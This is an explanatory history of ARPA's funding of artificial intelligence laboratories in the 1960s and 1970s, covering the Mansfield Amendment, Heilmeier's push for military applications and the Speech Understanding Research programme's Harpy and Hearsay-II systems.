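# ARPA funding of artificial intelligence research in the 1960s and 1970s

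## How did ARPA fund artificial intelligence, and how much went to each laboratory?

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) is a branch of the US Department of Defense that pays outside researchers to develop new technology. The department created it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, and renamed it DARPA in 1972. From 1962 to 1986, its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) handled computing research. IPTO soon became the main source of money for artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. Most of its AI funding went to four institutions: the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford University, the Carnegie Institute of Technology (Carnegie Mellon University from 1967) and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in California.

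AI was a tiny field when IPTO opened. Its founders had met at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, for which the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500. They already received some military money, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing. The Air Force paid for nearly all the work on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who helped create the program, then built up a group at Carnegie with modest Air Force and Navy support. At MIT, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project in 1957 on a spoken agreement with the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory, who gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. Industry was losing interest. IBM had done some of the earliest work, but an internal report from about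 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI.

### AI as command-and-control research

IPTO's first director, J. C. R. Licklider, was a psychologist who had studied hearing and then worked on information displays for air defence. He told Aspray and Norberg (1988), in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview*, that at the consulting firm Bolt Beranek and Newman he had programmed one of the first small interactive computers and hired Minsky and McCarthy as consultants. He therefore knew both men before he had government money to give them.

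ARPA had hired Licklider to improve command and control, the systems through which commanders learn what is happening and direct their forces. Most computers of the time ran jobs in batches and returned the results later, which was of little use to an officer in a crisis. Licklider wanted machines that people could question directly. Machines that could understand language, recognise patterns and help to solve problems were a natural extension of this, and in 1964 he called AI a key to advanced command-and-control systems. The National Research Council lists automatic theorem proving, natural-language processing and "intelligent automata", as well as computer graphics, as the work that he and his immediate successors supported under the heading of AI.

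The argument seems to have been sincere, but it was broad enough to justify many kinds of research. Of the first nine organisations that IPTO funded in 1963, eight had projects related to time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, finds this odd because the 1961 government report that led to the office's creation had not mentioned time-sharing. An argument that could justify time-sharing could also justify AI. It did not commit any laboratory to delivering a military system, which mattered later, when ARPA's directors began to ask for one.

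### How a laboratory got its money

Licklider generally chose people first and let them choose the projects. Carnegie's first award is the best-documented case. In *An Interview with Allen Newell* (Norberg 1991), Newell said that Licklider had $300,000 of year-end money in 1962 and about six weeks to spend it. Licklider wrote to the head of Carnegie's psychology department, whom he knew well, and asked for a letter in return. Carnegie sent one promising research in information processing and received the money. Newell had never heard of ARPA before. Licklider also went to Berkeley to ask Edward Feigenbaum, then a little-known assistant professor, to start an AI project. In *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (Aspray 1989), Feigenbaum said that his former teachers Newell and Simon had probably suggested him.

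Once IPTO had made contact, the researcher wrote a proposal and usually showed the office a draft. Feigenbaum described these proposals as "little more than a handshake", short statements of what the group thought important and roughly how it would do it. McCarthy remembered his as rather detailed, but he told Aspray (1989), in *An Interview with John McCarthy*, that the statement of work in the contract was always very short. ARPA never gave him all the money he asked for and never told him which parts of the plan to drop.

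Lawrence Roberts, who joined IPTO at the end of 1966 and ran it until 1973, told Norberg (1989), in *An Interview with Lawrence G. Roberts*, that a project needed approval only from him and ARPA's director. He often asked other contractors for their opinions, but no panel had to score the proposal. Once a project was approved, an Army or Air Force office drew up the contract and checked the accounts.

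In 1964 Licklider had the idea of creating "centres of excellence", university groups that would receive large, long-term and loosely specified support. Newell wrote the proposal for Carnegie to become one. He remembered the resulting award as a rolling three-year one, which ARPA extended by a year every year. Each negotiation therefore covered only work three years away, about which nobody could say much, so the paperwork contained almost no detail.

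Supervision was light, partly because IPTO had few staff. Roberts kept two to four people in the office, each in charge of $10 million or more, and wanted contracts to average about $1 million because he lacked the staff to oversee many small ones. Feigenbaum hardly ever saw Licklider or Ivan Sutherland, who succeeded Licklider in 1964. The 20 or 30 leading researchers met for a few days each year to describe their work to one another and to IPTO. Licklider had encouraged such gatherings from the start, and Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* quotes his recollection of getting "our gang" together at computing conferences and talking late into the night.

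For comparison, Feigenbaum estimated that a typical computer-science grant from the National Science Foundation, the main civilian agency for basic research, was $25,000 to $35,000 in those years, and that the most one could expect was $50,000 to $75,000. That paid for perhaps one research scientist, one student and a fraction of a professor's salary, too little to build a large experimental system. The National Institutes of Health gave him far more, but each renewal took his group half a year of work.

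### Freedom and its limits

Newell said that Carnegie received "no technical direction" from ARPA in the 1960s beyond conversations between like-minded people. The computer science group shared a computation centre with the rest of the university, and nobody wanted to work out which supplies belonged to ARPA. The two sides agreed that ARPA would pay 55% of the centre's budget and the university 45%, no questions asked. Around 1970 the department began to design C.mmp, a computer made of many small processors, using its existing ARPA funds and without telling the agency. Newell's view was that once ARPA had handed the money over, "that's our money now to go do what we want with", but Roberts was furious when he found out.

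These recollections come from people who benefited from the arrangement, speaking some twenty years later, and may be more favorable than the written records. But Newell did not present the freedom as a complete success. He said that his group had no plan for growth and that "we didn't do very much in the '60s". By early 1971, a series of departures had reduced the department to about seven faculty members.

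Licklider was at first unwilling to fund McCarthy at Stanford because he thought the two had been too close at Bolt Beranek and Newman. McCarthy suggested sending the proposal out for review. Licklider did not do that, but eventually gave him a small contract. Although McCarthy had been one of the earliest advocates of time-sharing, IPTO funded only AI research at Stanford, not research on time-sharing. His laboratory still had to build a time-sharing system to do its work. Because the system was not part of the research it owed ARPA, nobody wrote papers about it, and McCarthy thought that some of its innovations were lost as a result.

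Roberts gave the laboratories more direction. He told MIT to stop working on compilers, the programs that translate programming languages into machine instructions, because he expected improvements of no more than about 10%. He also told the universities that they would connect their machines to the ARPANET, his planned computer network, and that he would buy them no new computers until they had used up the capacity already on it. He said the researchers would have rejected the network if they had voted on it. Researchers therefore had real freedom to choose research problems, but much less freedom where IPTO had its own plans, particularly for equipment.

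A more serious complaint was that the money stayed in a small circle. Feigenbaum, himself an insider, gave a fair account of how outsiders saw it. To them there was an "in" group and an "out" group, and a student of Newell, Simon or Minsky was in. IPTO's directors also seem to have come mostly from a small circle. Sutherland and Roberts had worked together at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and when Sutherland took over IPTO he asked Roberts whether his group needed funding. Two years later ARPA recruited Roberts to run the office. The one director from outside the circle in this period was Robert Taylor, who came from NASA, had no doctorate and took charge in 1966. According to Feigenbaum, the researchers regarded Taylor as an anomaly and calmed down only when Roberts joined him as chief scientist.

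Feigenbaum answered that ARPA "was focused on excellence", whereas reviewers at the National Science Foundation disagreed so widely about computer science that most proposals scored near the middle of the scale. The results give him some support. The National Research Council credits ARPA's early money with a golden age of AI research and with turning scattered projects into a discipline. Roberts considered the people trained under the big university contracts the most important result, and many of them went on to lead the computer industry.

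But good results from the favoured laboratories cannot show what others would have done with the same money. McCarthy named the University of Texas at Austin as the earliest group interested in AI that never received ARPA funding. He also said that Argonne National Laboratory did its work on automated theorem proving without ARPA's help. The defence of the system probably holds for the first few groups, which were chosen when hardly anyone else was in the field, but it is weaker for the late 1960s, when there were more candidates.

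### The four laboratories

The clearest figure is for MIT. Project MAC, which began in 1963, was mainly a time-sharing project, but its contract also covered AI research. The National Research Council puts its budget at $2.3 million a year and the AI share at roughly one third, with few specific objectives attached. That share comes to about $0.8 million a year, but the estimate may not hold for 1970, because Roberts said that Project MAC grew while he was at IPTO.

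Stanford's AI effort began when McCarthy moved there, in 1962 by his own account and 1963 by the National Research Council's. The first contract paid mostly for students. The small PDP-1 computer was more or less a gift from its manufacturer, Digital Equipment Corporation. McCarthy soon wanted the company's much larger PDP-6, and he applied for a big increase in funding once Sutherland had replaced Licklider. The increase came in 1965, along with five major team projects. The dollar value of the increase is not established, and the closest indication is McCarthy's estimate that the PDP-6 cost about as much as 30 years of one person's work.

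Feigenbaum moved to Stanford in January 1965 and at first worked within McCarthy's budget. He was developing DENDRAL, a program that identified chemical compounds from laboratory measurements and became the first "expert system". Taylor later gave him a separate contract. Feigenbaum received about $200,000 from ARPA, apparently per year, until the mid-1970s. Licklider, then in his second term at IPTO, told him he should be asking for twice as much. His funding then rose to $400,000 and later to about $800,000.

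The figures for Carnegie all come from Newell's memory and cover computer science as a whole. ARPA first gave $300,000, and the 1964 proposal and the rolling award followed. ARPA was paying about $1.5 million a year by the late 1960s and about $1.8 million around 1970. Carnegie had no separate AI laboratory, and the money supported theorists and programming-language specialists as well as Newell's own students, so only an unknown share went to AI. The rolling award ended during the Vietnam War. For three years ARPA told the department to submit no proposals and to live on what it had already received, and after that it funded the department one year at a time.

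SRI came last, with a centre founded in 1966 under Charles Rosen to build automatons that could gather and transmit information in a hostile environment. The group soon settled on a mobile robot, Shakey, which needed fundamental work on planning and machine vision before it could do anything. No reliable figure has emerged for the ARPA contract. ARPA was probably not the only sponsor, since Feigenbaum believed that Nils Nilsson, one of the SRI researchers, also had Air Force money.

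### The totals, and why they do not add up

Even IPTO's overall budget is uncertain. The usual figure for Licklider's first year is about $11 million, which he split between computing and a behavioural-sciences programme he also ran. Norberg, in conversation with Newell, mentioned $9 million for ARPA's start in computing. For Taylor's time, the usual figure is about $19 million. Congressional records that Norberg showed Roberts listed $18 million for 1967 and about $28 million for 1971, but Roberts was sure the office's budget was about $50 million by the time he left.

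Neither man could fully explain that last gap. Roberts suspected that a whole budget category was missing from the list. He also described a practice that makes any comparison by year unreliable. Licklider had paid for Project MAC as much as three years ahead, so Roberts could skip its payments for a time, spend the year's appropriation on new projects, and then ask Congress for the higher level of spending as if it were already normal.

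The one overall figure for AI alone comes from Licklider, who wrote to the heads of the AI laboratories in April 1975 that ARPA had been supporting basic research in the field for more than ten years and had spent more than $50 million on it. That averages a little over $4 million a year if the count starts with the first contracts of 1962 and 1963. The figure is round, and Licklider gave it while explaining why a new director wanted to know what the money had bought, so it shows little more than the order of magnitude. It is consistent with Roberts's statement that basic research at the universities, in all of computing, stayed at roughly $15 million a year while the rest of IPTO's budget grew. AI would then have received somewhat under a third of that $15 million.

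| Year | Recipient | Sum | Scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Carnegie | $300,000 | First award, information processing | Newell, to Norberg |
| 1960s | MIT, Project MAC | $2.3 million a year | Time-sharing and AI | National Research Council |
| 1960s | MIT, AI part of Project MAC | About $0.8 million a year | AI alone | One third of the line above |
| 1965 | Stanford, McCarthy's laboratory | Not established | AI, including a PDP-6 computer | |
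| From 1966 | SRI | Not established | AI and the robot Shakey | |
| 1967 | IPTO | $18 million | Whole office, appropriated | Congressional records, in Norberg |
| Late 1960s | Carnegie | About $1.5 million a year | All computer science | Newell, to Norberg |
| About 1970 | Carnegie | About $1.8 million a year | All computer science | Newell, to Norberg |
| 1971 | IPTO | About $28 million | Whole office, appropriated | Congressional records, in Norberg |
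| By 1973 | IPTO | About $50 million a year | Whole office, from memory | Roberts, to Norberg |
| Mid-1970s onward | Stanford, Feigenbaum's group | $200,000, rising to about $800,000 | One AI group | Feigenbaum, to Aspray |
| About 1963 to 1975 | All recipients | Over $50 million in total | Basic research in AI | Licklider's message of April 1975 |

Nobody has a clean annual series for AI funding, largely because of how IPTO kept its books. AI reportedly had no budget line of its own until 1968. Roberts said that when he arrived the office had only a list of contracts, and that he grouped them under headings such as artificial intelligence to sell them to Congress. Before that, AI money was included in larger awards like Project MAC. Computers were among the largest costs, and these are hard to divide among projects because the machines were shared. Feigenbaum's chemistry program ran on McCarthy's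 PDP-6, and Carnegie's machine served the entire university.

IPTO also changed how it classified AI work, so a rise or fall in one budget line may not mean that the laboratories received more or less money. The Defense Department separates basic research (6.1) from exploratory development aimed at an application (6.2). Roberts moved projects between the two according to what Congress would accept, and relied more on 6.2 after the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 tied defence research to military functions. By 1975 the office was budgeting AI under the name "Intelligent Systems". This included intelligent terminals, which few people would count as AI, while research on understanding speech and images, which most people would, had separate headings.

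## What did the Mansfield Amendment and the new ARPA leadership change?

In the 1960s, IPTO could justify funding AI research by its general promise for command and control. From late 1969 Congress wanted a closer link between each research project and a military use, and from the mid-1970s ARPA's director wanted one too. These two changes happened about five years apart and worked differently, though many accounts treat them as one event.

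### The amendment and its successor

Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate and a critic of the Vietnam War, thought the armed forces were paying for too much research that belonged to civilian agencies. His amendment became section 203 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969), the act that authorised military procurement and research for fiscal year 1970. The section barred spending any of the act's money on research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

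Opponents of the war wanted such a limit, and so did the House Appropriations Committee, which was concerned about waste. In 1968 the committee had complained that the Defense Department was buying "volumes of studies on a myriad of topics", some with little apparent military use.

The amendment became law on 19 November 1969. It covered only funds in that year's act, so it applied only to the fiscal year ending in June 1970. That October Congress passed a weaker test in section 204 of *Public Law 91-441* (1970). A project now needed only to have, in the Secretary of Defense's opinion, "a potential relationship to a military function or operation". But the new clause applied to more money, covering defence funds authorised by "this or any other Act". In 1988 Congress put almost the same words into the permanent US Code. The 1970 act also recorded Congress's view that the government should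 support more basic research and fund a larger share of it through the National Science Foundation.

Histories of AI often date the Mansfield Amendment to 1973, about three years after the strict test had ended. The wrong date puts the law just before the funding troubles of the mid-1970s and makes it look like their immediate cause.

### What the review stopped

In December 1969 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered a review of all current research. Managers had to explain in writing how each project related to a military function and end any project that did not. Nobody defined these terms. Mansfield then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to find out what had happened. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970) gives the results.

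| Organisation | Basic research projects reviewed | Projects rejected | Fiscal 1970 money in rejected projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | About $0.4 million |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | About $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | About $3.9 million |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | None |
| ARPA | About 400 | 0 | None |

The services rejected 434 projects, or 6.5% of the total. Only 220 of these had fiscal 1970 money. They had $8.8 million between them, about 2% of the department's $379 million for basic research that year. Most of the $8.8 million had already gone out or supported the services' own laboratories, so the review cancelled only $2.2 million of planned spending. The long-term effect was larger, because many of the projects had run for years and would probably have continued. The rejected Air Force projects with fiscal 1970 money had received nearly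 $19 million in earlier years.

The decisions depended heavily on who made them. The Navy's first reviewers rejected five of 200 general physics projects, and their superiors raised the number of rejections to 47. The Army's research office in North Carolina rejected 28 projects with current funding, but Army headquarters reinstated half of them. The Navy ended a 14-year study of tooth decay partly because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. Officials told GAO that nearly any project could qualify "by use of the proper phrases".

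ARPA rejected no projects in its 1970 review, requiring only that each have at least one possible military application. Its director, Eberhardt Rechtin, told a House committee that he had already reviewed every project for military value in late 1967 and early 1968, before the amendment. GAO was not fully convinced and questioned several of ARPA's behavioural-science projects. One was a project costing nearly $9.6 million to develop computer tools for social scientists, which GAO thought might belong to the National Science Foundation. GAO's report shows that the 1970 review did not end any ARPA project in AI, but GAO did not examine those projects in the same way, so the report is not evidence that auditors approved of them.

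Work close to AI elsewhere in the Defense Department did attract criticism. GAO's *Need to Strengthen Management Control over the Basic Research Program*, an audit of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, listed a $261,000 project on automatically analyzing English sentences among those that did not seem closely related to the Air Force's mission. The researchers hoped to use computers to index, condense and translate large collections of text, a capability an intelligence officer might well have wanted.

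### How the rule outlasted the law

Military relevance was already a requirement in principle. A 1954 executive order had told federal agencies to limit their basic research to areas close to their missions, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense said that the amendment did not change this policy. But officials now had to put more in writing. In January 1970 Rechtin required every request for a new or extended ARPA project to include a section on its relevance to the Defense Department and ARPA's mission. The Air Force issued regulations requiring a "direct and coherent relationship" to one of its functions and a written judgement on whether another agency should pay instead. GAO recommended that the Defense Department consider similar rules for its other research organisations. The weaker law of October 1970 did not require anyone to withdraw these requirements.

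Lawrence Roberts was responsible for making the military case at IPTO. "We had to make it work for the military", he told Norberg, although he believed that computing research would help the whole country and that Congress understood this too. Giving AI its own heading made it easier to sell, but also gave Congress something definite to question or refuse. Congress did refuse some of ARPA's ideas. It turned down research on faster tunnelling, for example, because it would mainly have benefited highways and other civilian projects. Roberts said he watched which programmes ran into trouble and built his budgets to avoid the same objections.

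Congress also wanted more exploratory development (6.2) and less basic research (6.1). In the congressional records that Norberg showed Roberts, IPTO's appropriation is a single line until 1971, when a 6.2 line called "Distributed Information Systems" is added. None of this reduced the office's total budget while Roberts was there. He said ARPA's directors were happy to give computing a growing share of the agency's money as long as he could sell the work to Congress.

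Research directed at an application can still produce basic results. SRI's robot Shakey had a military justification from the start and led to fundamental work on planning and vision. Telepolis is too strict in holding that such research is no longer basic, which is its reason for arguing that the amendment did lasting harm even after Congress softened it. But the written rules gave later directors an accepted reason to ask what a project was for, and George Heilmeier asked this much more persistently than his predecessors had.

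### Heilmeier's case for a mission agency

When Heilmeier took over the agency, it had officially been called DARPA since 1972, but he recalled that people still used either name, depending on the audience. Heilmeier (2007) dated his term from late 1974 to the end of 1977, while other accounts give 1975 as the start. He was an electronics researcher who had worked on the liquid crystal display at the company RCA and had then supervised electronics, physical sciences and computing research from the Pentagon. According to Licklider, he heard a lot of criticism there of ARPA, and of IPTO in particular, from other defence offices.

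Every ARPA project needed an order signed by the director before any money went out. Heilmeier said that some of his predecessors had stopped reading these orders. He read them all and sent back comments. He also made his staff answer a standard set of questions, which they called "the Catechism":

- What are you trying to do, in plain language?
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice?
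- What is new in your approach, and why do you think it can succeed?
- If it succeeds, what difference will it make to national security?
- What are the risks, and how will you reduce them?
- How long will it take, how much will it cost, and what are the "midterm and final exams"?

Most researchers could answer the first three questions. AI laboratories used to contracts that didn't specify a product, such as Newell's rolling award at Carnegie, found it harder to answer the question about national security and meet the demand for tests along the way.

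Heilmeier said that some university researchers felt entitled to ARPA's money. One visitor told him his job was "just to get the money to us" and he should not ask for results. Heilmeier replied that ARPA would fund good ideas wherever they came from, including "Succotash College". His position was reasonable, since few laboratories had shared the AI money in the 1960s. But funding separate ideas does not necessarily keep a large research group together. Robert Kahn, who led IPTO from 1979 to 1985, recalled that ARPA phased out a programme to develop centres of excellence because it had decided to work on specific ideas instead.

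Heilmeier regarded the armed services as ARPA's customers. He argued that if the agency quickly solved a problem they cared about, they would be more willing to listen when it proposed something that sounded impossible. His main example, an aircraft that radar could hardly detect, was one of six "silver bullets" he presented to the Secretary of Defense. Others included finding submarines at long range, putting lasers in space, building command systems that adapted to the commander, and predicting when vehicles would break down.

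Heilmeier objected to research that had no intended military user. It is hard to call him an opponent of risky research, since the silver bullets were ambitious projects. AI could contribute to several of them, but it was not one itself.

### Licklider's message of April 1975

Licklider, who had returned to run IPTO in 1974, had to carry out this policy. On Easter Sunday 1975 he began a long message to the heads of the AI laboratories, including McCarthy at Stanford, Newell at Carnegie, Patrick Winston at MIT and Nils Nilsson at SRI. He held it until he had met Heilmeier again the next day, and sent it on 2 April. The message is in Russell (1975), a file of McCarthy's mail from ARPA that also contains a later note from David Russell, Licklider's colleague at IPTO.

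Licklider wrote that ARPA's leaders were increasingly neglecting basic research in favour of immediate military problems. They did not want to start research unless a military "buyer" was ready to take it over as soon as the idea was clear. They also judged IPTO's programmes by asking for the opinions of the defence offices that might use the results.

ARPA's long support for AI had become a weakness. Licklider admitted that any director would ask what national defence had gained from more than ten years and $50 million of basic research, and most people answered "I don't know" or even "nothing". IPTO pointed to techniques that had come out of AI, including a large part of time-sharing, and to programs that worked at the level of human experts, such as DENDRAL in chemistry, MYCIN in medicine and MACSYMA in mathematics. None of these was a weapon, and Licklider thought the officials really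 wanted to know "where are the intelligent weapon systems?" He wrote that they would have understood intelligent support systems, but that weapons dominated their thinking, even though the Defense Department spent more on operations and maintenance than on buying equipment.

Newell later remembered Heilmeier citing $35 million and adding, "Now it's time to deliver", according to an interview quoted by Telepolis. Licklider's figure of $50 million is probably closer to what people at ARPA were saying, because he wrote it down at the time.

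The message lists what Heilmeier wanted from IPTO: computers that could read Morse code through noise and pick out key words in speech, help with sonar, better command and control, and solutions to the department's software problems. Speech understanding had just been added, on condition that the military had a clear use for it. Licklider's own list included automatic interpretation of photographs and a system to guide poorly trained mechanics through complex repairs. These had obvious military uses, so the two men agreed that AI should help the armed forces. But Licklider expected the largest benefits to come from new methods, while Heilmeier wanted to know who in the department needed the work and would put money into it now.

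After the Monday meeting, Licklider reported definite instructions for the "Intelligent Systems" budget. ARPA would no longer fund the field in an "open-ended stream-of-research way". It wanted most of the AI research it supported to test whether the field could meet real defence needs. Licklider and Russell were to ask other agencies, such as the National Science Foundation, to take over the basic research or at least pay for more of it. Some contracts would get extensions of perhaps six months while the work changed direction. The budget would not fall "for the time being", but it now had to cover some applications as well. If IPTO moved too slowly, Licklider expected Heilmeier to decide the allocations himself.

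Licklider disliked the policy but accepted part of the criticism behind it. He wrote that IPTO "is (and always has been) weak" in its connections with the rest of the Defense Department. He proposed that IPTO also contract with companies and military laboratories to turn university research into working systems. The office would at first have to manage on a "level or declining budget", but he hoped that successful applications would eventually bring in more money for basic research too. He thought he could either leave and fight the policy or stay and go along with it.

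He was already planning to return to MIT that September and feared that Heilmeier would replace him with someone strongly oriented toward applications. IPTO's directors had usually chosen their own successors, but this time, according to Telepolis, Heilmeier picked Russell, an Army colonel.

### Stanford's proposal

Stanford had felt the pressure before Licklider's message arrived. In February 1975, McCarthy (1975) wrote to Licklider about rewriting the laboratory's proposal to meet ARPA's criteria. He promised an introduction that almost any non-scientist could follow and moved the technical material to appendices. He kept that material because he needed it to explain how the new work differed from what others had done. One of his group leaders said Licklider's detailed comments had "restored his faith in the government".

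Licklider had also asked whether the proposal could leave out all mention of chess. McCarthy answered with a comparison from the Soviet researcher A. S. Kronrod, who had called chess the fruit fly of AI. McCarthy wrote that elephants are more useful than fruit flies, but nobody can keep a thousand elephants in a bottle while studying their genetics. His answer summarized the researchers' case for open-ended work, which was that a problem with no practical value may be the easiest place to learn something of great practical value. McCarthy weakened this argument by admitting that most chess programs had been written for sport and had taught researchers little. He said that Stanford was using chess only to study how people reason.

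His group's work on formal reasoning, which expresses arguments in a logic that a computer can check, faced the same difficulty. In *1974 ARPA Project Summary*, McCarthy (1975) reported that the group had used its proof-checking program to produce a formal description of the programming language Pascal. He called this a major step toward a practical system for verifying programs. The Defense Department had a serious software problem, so the work had a plausible military use, though perhaps a distant one.

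ARPA replied in August, while it was still reviewing the proposal. Stanford had asked for considerably more money than was available, and headquarters was not willing "to spend so much on Formal Reasoning" because it thought research on mathematical proofs had little bearing on "tangible Defense problems". ARPA also found one section still too vague, but it liked the reoriented vision research. Two days later, Russell wrote that a final decision would have to wait for a budget review with the director on 3 September. The exchange does not settle how much formal reasoning lost, but it shows that under the new policy ARPA welcomed the laboratory's moves toward applications and expected it to defend its most theoretical work.

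### Cut or redirected?

Licklider's message supports describing the plan for fiscal 1976 (July 1975 to June 1976) as "redirected". Intelligent Systems was to receive the same dollar amount as in the year before, excluding a new programme on intelligent terminals. But if applications took some of that money, basic research received less. Before the Monday meeting, Licklider had also expected "major deferrals" in all of IPTO's basic research, and he was still waiting for the decision when he sent the message.

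Inflation reduced the value of a level budget. The Consumer Price Index, published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, rose by about 9% in 1975 and almost 6% in 1976. Intelligent Systems would therefore have lost roughly 7% of its purchasing power in fiscal 1976 even if ARPA kept its promise. The index is only a rough guide for laboratories, whose main costs were salaries and computers, but a level budget clearly bought less than before.

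The shift is easier to see over a longer period, although the available figures cover all of IPTO, not just AI. Basic research reportedly fell from about 60% of the office's budget in the early 1970s to 42% in fiscal 1980. If the total budget had stayed the same, spending on basic research would have fallen by 30%. Because consumer prices also nearly doubled between 1972 and 1980, IPTO's total budget would have had to grow to about 2.8 times its 1972 size for basic research to keep its purchasing power.

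The starting figure of 60% is uncertain. Roberts's figure of $15 million a year for basic research at universities is a little over half of IPTO's 1971 total in the congressional records, which is reasonably close to 60%, but less than a third of the total he remembered. He also recalled that the office's budget dipped for a few years after he left in 1973 and later rose well above its old level. The 30% fall therefore only illustrates what the changing shares imply, and the actual loss could have been larger or smaller.

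ARPA's total funding also fell in constant dollars from 1970 to 1976, according to testimony to Congress. Consumer prices rose by about 47% over those years, so even a budget that stayed level in dollars would have lost almost a third of its purchasing power. Heilmeier remembered having to "fight for every dollar", because some members of Congress preferred to move money from research into weapons that were closer to use. The AI laboratories would probably have faced some cuts in real funding under any director, but Heilmeier chose to make basic research share its money with applications.

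## Why did ARPA stop funding speech understanding?

Speech Understanding Research (SUR) was an ARPA programme, from 1971 to 1976, to build computers that could understand connected speech, in which people do not pause between words. Unlike most of IPTO's AI contracts, it had numerical targets and a deadline. One system met the targets on time, but ARPA did not pay for the second five years that Lawrence Roberts had planned. Before the final tests, the agency had budgeted for less speech research, and the lack of a military user probably mattered more than the scores.

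### From 10,000 words to 1,000

Roberts started the programme while running IPTO. According to the National Research Council, he wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. Bill Woods, who worked on speech at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), recalled that the system also had to work in real time, with noisy input, within three years. His recollection appears in Science Applications Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975), the record of a meeting between ARPA's contractors and possible government users.

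Roberts went ahead against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee under John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Laboratories. Roberts remembered Pierce saying that nobody could make a computer understand human speech. Pierce had also attacked the field in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, a secondary history, quotes him comparing the field's appeal to funders with the appeal of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". Pierce's best-known committee for the Academy had reported in 1966 on machine translation, not speech, so Roberts may have been partly remembering the letter. The letter also gave a reason for the kind of programme Roberts wanted, because Pierce wrote that speech recognisers would remain very limited until they could understand what people were saying.

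ARPA asked a study group under Allen Newell whether the plan was feasible. In May 1971 the group answered that three years was too short, but that five years offered a reasonable chance of meeting easier targets:

- a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, with an artificial grammar and a single limited task
- connected speech from many cooperative speakers of General American English
- a quiet room and a good microphone
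- semantic errors in less than 10% of sentences
- processing in a few times real time, on a computer that could carry out 100 million instructions per second
- a demonstration in 1976

A semantic error is one that would make the computer do the wrong thing, so a missed "the" usually does not count. Newell and Woods both belonged to the study group, and their institutions later received contracts, so they had an interest in recommending the programme and setting targets they could reach. But the targets were not easy, because almost nobody had experience with connected speech.

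Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years, about a tenth of the $28 million listed in congressional records for all of IPTO in 1971. The main contractors were Carnegie Mellon, BBN, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the System Development Corporation (SDC), which grew out of the RAND Corporation. NASA's *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (1977), the proceedings of a later workshop, also lists four specialist contractors, among them Haskins Laboratories and the University of California at Berkeley. Lincoln Laboratory and SRI tested preliminary systems in 1974. By late 1975 only Carnegie Mellon, BBN and a joint team from SDC and SRI were still building full systems.

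### How Harpy and Hearsay-II worked

The sound of a sentence is often not enough to identify its words. Early in the programme, researchers asked people to transcribe speech from spectrograms, which are pictures of how its frequencies change over time. Woods said that the transcribers made errors about 25% of the time, even when they could name several possible sounds. In a second experiment, a computer listed the words that fitted a partial transcription, and people chose among them using their knowledge of grammar and meaning. They identified 96% of the words, and in nearly all their errors they confused "a" and "the". The teams wanted to give computers the same kinds of knowledge about grammar and meaning.

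Carnegie Mellon built two very different systems. Bruce Lowerre developed Harpy after comparing two of the university's earlier programs, as his 1976 thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, explains. One of them, Dragon, stored everything it needed in one network and checked every possible path, which made it accurate but slow. Harpy used a similar network but searched much less of it:

1. Before anyone spoke, the researchers combined the permitted sentences, the pronunciation of each word and the ways sounds change between words into a single network. Each path through it represented one way of saying one permitted sentence.
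2. When someone spoke, Harpy divided the sound into short segments and compared them with stored patterns of that speaker's sounds.
3. It followed many paths at once, scoring how well each matched the segments so far.
4. After each segment it kept the best path and its close competitors, and dropped the others.
5. When the sentence ended, the best remaining path gave the words.

With this method, now called beam search, Harpy did not have to go back after a wrong guess. Harpy's main weakness was that it could recognise only sentences already in the network. The network also took a lot of memory, which made it hard to extend to the 10,000 words Roberts had first wanted.

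Hearsay-II used separate programs instead of a single network. Each program had one kind of knowledge, such as how to recognise syllables or which words can form a phrase. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* how these programs shared their guesses through a database called the "blackboard". One program might post both "tell" and "till" as possible words, with a rating for each. Another could then test which made a sensible phrase with the nearby words and change the ratings. A scheduler chose which guesses to work on next.

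This design made it easier to add new kinds of knowledge, and it did not need a complete list of permitted sentences. Other researchers adopted it for tasks such as interpreting images and working out the structure of proteins. But Hearsay-II ran 2 to 20 times slower than Harpy.

### What the final tests found

Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Harpy on 8 September 1976. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* gives the error rates for both of the university's systems.

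| System | Task and vocabulary | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | Retrieving documents, 1,011 words | Three men and two women | 5% semantic error |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon), simple grammar | Same task and vocabulary | About 100 sentences from its training data | 16% semantic error |
| Hearsay-II, more complex grammar | Same task and vocabulary | About 100 sentences from its training data | 26% semantic error |
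| HWIM (BBN) | Managing a travel budget, over 1,000 words | Three speakers | About half of sentences understood |
| SDC's system | Questions about warships, target of 1,000 words | Not established | Less than 90% understood |

Harpy had half the permitted error rate, and the main doubt is about how much tuning it needed. The study group had allowed "slight" tuning to each speaker, and Harpy needed 20 to 30 sentences from each. In a separate test on strings of spoken digits, its word error rate rose from 2% to 7% when it used general sound patterns for 20 speakers, and to 11% over the telephone. Harpy met the targets but was far from the system Roberts had imagined.

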